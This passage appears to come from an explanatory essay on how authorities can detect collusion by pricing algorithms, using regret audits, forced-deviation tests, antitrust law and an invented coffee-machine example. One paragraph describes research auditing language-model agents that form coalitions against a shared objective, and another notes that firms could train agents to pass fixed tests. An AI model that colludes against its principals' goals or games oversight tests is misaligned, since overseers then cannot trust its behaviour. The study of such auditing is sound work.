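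This is good evidence that conduct changed, but not that any railway had cheated and brought on a punishment. In Green and Porter's theory, weak demand alone sets off the price wars, so the records might contain no deviation. Ellison (1994) re-examined the same cartel, looked for signs of secret price cuts, and found some support for Green and Porter's theory. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, added commodity-market shocks and outside transport rates, which Porter had left out. They found that unexpected commodity shocks had triggered the unstable periods. An auditor who imposes the deviation avoids this dispute about causes.

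Slade (1992), in *Vancouver's Gasoline-Price Wars*, tried to infer the strategies themselves. Managers of petrol stations in part of Vancouver competed daily and based each price on the previous period's prices. Unexpected changes in demand occasionally set off price wars. These wars take prices to levels that the stations don't reach in settled play, which lets an economist estimate how each station responds at those levels.

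A demand shock affects every seller at once, so sellers can appear to respond to each other when they don't. Suppose two sellers ignore each other, and each sets its price according to local demand plus some random variation of its own. Demand carries over from one day to the next with a correlation of 0.8, and it accounts for half the variance in each seller's price. A regression of one seller's price on the other's price from the day before would give a coefficient of 0.4. The seller would seem to follow 40 percent of its rival's price changes, although it never looks at them. If one seller were forced to cut its price, the other would not respond.

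A shock that affects only one seller comes closer to a forced deviation. If one station's wholesale cost falls and its rival's does not, the economist can see how the rival reacts to the resulting price cut. But the cost change usually lasts, so the price cut resembles a permanent deviation more than a one-period deviation. The rival may also know about the lower cost and tolerate a cut that it would otherwise have punished.

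Other evidence can supply information missing from price data. In *Cartel Instability and Price Wars*, Clark, Duarte and Houde (2024) studied a petrol price war in Québec City in 2000 that fell between two periods of coordination. They combined price and sales data with testimony from a government investigation into how the war began. An authority could similarly use an agent's logs to find out which inputs came before a price cut.

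The best-known field evidence on pricing software comes from the 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues. Hartline and colleagues summarise it as finding that prices rose substantially after both firms in a duopoly switched from manual to algorithmic pricing. This suggests that adoption harmed customers, but the rise could have come from agents that learned to punish, agents that never learned to undercut, or a common software supplier. Clark and Ershov, two of the German study's authors, note in their 2023 overview, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, that third parties can help cartels coordinate and share information.

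Economic Policy's *Protecting consumers from AI-powered collusion* summarises Harrington's proposed test for whether competitors have agreed to adopt a third party's pricing algorithm. If they have, the algorithm's prices should rise as more of them adopt it, and adopters should charge more on average than non-adopters. The test is for an agreement between firms, so it doesn't require the algorithm to punish anyone.

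### Auditing a seller's own records

Hartline and colleagues want sellers to prove from their own logs that they are not colluding. The log records each price, the resulting sales, and the probability with which the algorithm chose that price. The auditor uses these data to estimate calibrated regret, the profit the seller missed by not replacing one of its prices with another.

Suppose both sellers in the two-price market always charge the high price. One of them earns 0.3375 per period but would have earned 0.3679 at the low price if its rival's prices had stayed the same, so its regret is 0.0304. If both sellers always charge the low price, neither has any regret, because the high price would have earned it less. The audit would therefore fail a seller that always charges the high price in the first case and pass one that always charges the low price in the second.

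An auditor can estimate what the low price would have earned only if the log includes periods in which the seller charged it. The seller's own random experiments provide these periods, so nobody has to force a deviation. If the algorithm chooses a price only 2 percent of the time, the auditor gives each of those observations fifty times the weight, which makes the estimate noisy. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), the number of periods that guarantees a reliable test grows with the inverse square of the smallest probability of any price being chosen, so halving that probability quadruples the data needed. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* drops the requirement that sellers try every price and, where data are missing, assumes the highest regret compatible with the seller's records.

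The audit does not distinguish genuine from spurious collusion. Two win-stay-lose-shift sellers that have settled at the high price have the same regret as two that always price high, because the calculation holds the rival's prices at their recorded values and leaves out how the rival would have reacted to a price cut. This is an advantage if the authority only wants to stop uncompetitive pricing, but an authority that wants to know why prices are high still needs a deviation test.

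A seller can also pass by appearing to have higher costs. In the 2020 market, a seller with a unit cost of 1 that charges 1.78 against a rival at the same price clearly has regret. But if the auditor accepted a cost of about 1.32, 1.78 would be the seller's best price on the grid, and it would have no regret. The 2025 refinement found the same problem with Q-learners and recommends that authorities investigate which costs are reasonable in the market in question.

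An audit that examines only one seller's prices can miss coordination. Suppose two sellers, when competing, would each charge a high price half the time, independently of each other. If they instead coordinated to charge it in the same periods, each seller's own prices would look the same as before. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) proves that tests of one seller's price level cannot detect this coordination. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would flag it only 5 percent of the time, however much data the authority had.

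Regret can also help auditors outside markets. *Colosseum* (2026) uses it to audit language-model agents that are supposed to cooperate on a shared task. It measures whether some agents form a coalition that pursues its own aims at the expense of the joint objective, and compares their messages with their actions. This is nearly the reverse of the pricing problem, because the authority wants the agents to cooperate and the harm comes from deviation.

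### Proposals for testing algorithms

Harrington (2018) proposes using tests like these to decide whether a pricing algorithm is legal. He would prohibit algorithms with certain properties, such as punishing a rival's price cuts in a way that supports high prices. An authority would look for the property in the code, or feed the algorithm different inputs and observe its prices. He suggests varying only the rivals' prices while covering a representative range of costs and demand, which makes the number of tests more manageable.

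A good property to prohibit would be common among collusive algorithms and rare among competitive ones. Harrington measures this by a likelihood ratio, the property's frequency among collusive algorithms divided by its frequency among competitive ones. Cutting price in response to a rival's cut would have a low ratio, because a seller that maximises its current profit also responds that way. A cut much larger than that seller would make is a better candidate. Harrington proposes finding such properties by simulating markets, comparing the algorithms that end at high prices with those that end at low prices, and then repeating the simulations with the suspect algorithms prohibited.

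That last step matters because a prohibition that seems sensible may not lower prices. Courthoud's agents reached high prices without seeing their rivals' prices. Sivachandran and Paleja penalised retaliation, but the penalty alone removed only part of the extra profit.

Den Boer and colleagues set five minimum requirements for a claim that an algorithm can learn to collude in practice. Demand should be random, and the firms should not know the demand function in advance. Researchers should measure the profit that firms care about, including what they earn while learning. The algorithms should not need to start at the same moment. Finally, an algorithm should perform well against reasonable competitive alternatives, since otherwise a firm would have little reason to choose it.

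Exp3, a standard learning algorithm that ignores the rival's price, illustrates the last requirement. At a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learners each earn the Nash profit plus 49 percent of the gap between the Nash and monopoly profits, over the period that matters most to them. If one firm switches to Exp3, its share of that gap rises to 62 percent and the remaining Q-learner's falls to 26 percent. Q-learning is therefore a considerable risk for a firm that doesn't know which algorithm its rival will use.

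The requirements are sensible for predicting whether independent firms will end up colluding, but an authority investigating a particular market doesn't need all of them. If two firms already use algorithms that keep prices high, their customers pay those prices whether or not one firm could have chosen a better algorithm. If both firms made a poor choice, a common supplier or an agreement might explain why.

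### What the law asks for

American courts generally look for an agreement. Hartline and colleagues explain that high prices do not violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, if firms reach them only by anticipating each other's reactions. In 1988 Stephen Breyer, then a judge, gave a practical reason, asking how a court could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions. Harrington replies that a court could instead prohibit a type of algorithm, and suggests that the Federal Trade Commission Act's ban on unfair methods of competition could cover it. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that such conduct already counts as tacit agreement, and that courts can order firms to avoid anticompetitive algorithms without controlling prices.

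European law raises a similar difficulty. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and concerted practices between firms. Brambilla (2025), in *Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, argues that this prohibition leaves a gap when self-learning algorithms coordinate without human input. Marty (2024), in *Les collusions algorithmiques*, found cases in which algorithms carried out an agreement, served as a common intermediary or exchanged signals, but still classed collusion that algorithms start on their own as a potential risk.

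Recent American settlements concern shared data more than learned behaviour. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the November 2025 judgment against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, lets the company use only data at least twelve months old. The judgment also limits RealPage's reports to statewide figures and imposes a court-appointed monitor, but does not ban algorithmic pricing. The US Justice Department says it can still bring criminal charges where it can prove an agreement between competitors. Hovenkamp's *Algorithmic Price Fixing* describes a July 2026 decree, negotiated by the department with the property manager Willow Bridge, that also restricts exchanges of information.

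A deviation test would add little to cases like these, because the authority has to show what the firms shared or agreed. It would matter much more under a rule like Harrington's, where the algorithm's response to a price cut is the offence.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* distinguishes two ways to build testing into the law. Under a per se rule, an algorithm that fails a fixed test announced in advance is illegal, whatever its effects. Under a rule of reason, the authority chooses inputs that suit the market and weighs the results with other evidence. Fixed tests are more predictable, but firms could train their agents to pass them. A rule of reason seems safer for deviation tests, because the right size and length of the forced price cut depend on the market.

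### Whether harm requires a punishment mechanism

An authority can show that customers are paying too much without proving that the agents use punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reject the punishment explanation for their agents but still regard the high prices as harmful. They argue that addressing the harm requires a different remedy from addressing the mechanism, since an authority can monitor any outcome but can deter only an agent that follows a rule.

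The choice of remedy depends on what keeps prices high. Better learning should end spurious collusion, but if punishment sustains the prices, limiting retaliation is more promising. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest disrupting the pairs of agents, for example by retraining one agent or letting a new seller enter. This works on frozen policies, but agents that keep learning can rebuild high prices, so the authority would have to keep checking.

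It seems reasonable to use prices and regret to decide whether to intervene, and deviation tests to decide how. Requiring proof of punishment in every case would leave customers unprotected from spurious collusion, while intervening on the basis of high prices alone would penalise firms whose costs the authority has underestimated.

### From results to conclusions

Each row gives the most that one result supports when the auditor has copies of the agents and a reasonable estimate of demand.

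| Result | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|
| **Response:** the responder cuts its price below the baseline after a forced cut | The forced cut caused the response |
| **Profitability:** the cut would have paid if the responder had not reacted, but loses money when it does | The response deters this particular cut from this starting point |
| **Upward shock:** the responder also cuts its price after a forced rise | The response is not specific to undercutting, though it may still deter it |
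| **Null comparison:** untrained agents rarely show the same pattern | Training probably produced the pattern |
| **Null comparison:** untrained agents often show it | The pattern alone is weak evidence that the agents learned to punish |
| **Best-response gain:** neither seller can gain by any plan from the settled prices | Each frozen policy deters every deviation by the other, if the demand estimate is right |
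| **Best-response gain:** a seller could gain substantially | The other's policy does not deter that seller's best plan |
| **Rematching:** prices fall with unfamiliar partners | The high prices depend on the original pairing, which may still involve punishment |
| **Rematching:** prices stay high | The agents can keep prices high with other partners, with or without punishment |

In an invented example, shops A and B sell competing coffee machines that cost them €100 each, and their pricing agents have both charged €178 for months. Demand follows the 2020 formula, with prices multiplied by 100 and 100 potential buyers a day, so each shop earns about €3,230 a day. The authority has copies of both agents and estimates a competitive price of €147. Customers therefore seem to be overpaying by about a fifth, but the records don't show why.

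The authority freezes the copies and forces A to charge €162 for one day:

| Day | A's price | B's price | A's profit compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €162 (forced) | €178 | +€321 |
| 2 | €170 | €165 | −€455 |
| 3 | €174 | €172 | −€193 |
| 4 | €178 | €178 | €0 |

A loses €327 overall when it cuts its price and B's agent can react. When the authority repeats the test but holds B's price at €178, A gains €544, so B's reaction costs A €871 and deters the cut.

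The result changes when B makes the same price cut. B gains €321 on the first day. On the second, A lowers its price only to €174, which costs B €217 before both return to €178. B gains €104 overall, so A's agent does not deter the cut.

Next, the authority forces A to raise its price to €193, and B responds by cutting its own to €165, so B's agent is evidently not reacting specifically to undercutting. The authority also obtains untrained versions of the software and finds that 30 percent of the pairs that settle at similar prices show the same drop, loss and return, so it can't be very confident that B's agent learned to punish. But however B's agent came to respond this way, A would lose money by cutting its price for a day.

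The authority then searches for the best plan against each copy. It finds no plan that would earn A more than staying at €178. B, however, could earn about 4.5 percent more by charging €162 every day, because A's agent would settle at €174 and go no lower. Finally, the authority pairs each agent with agents from other shops, and prices fall to around €150, so the high prices depend on this particular pairing.

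The authority can conclude that prices are probably well above the competitive level and that A has no profitable way to undercut B. But B could gain by lowering its price, so the authority cannot claim that the two agents hold each other to the high price. B's price is high because its agent has not learned that a lower one would be more profitable. Retraining B's agent might therefore lower prices, while retraining A's agent against B's current agent would give it no reason to change.

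These results apply only to the copies the authority tested. If the firms update their agents every week, the authority should repeat the forced cuts on each new version. If B's agent deters A's cut in eleven of twelve weekly versions, the authority could describe the deterrence as persistent over those three months, but if it appears in only two, the high prices in the other ten weeks would need another explanation.
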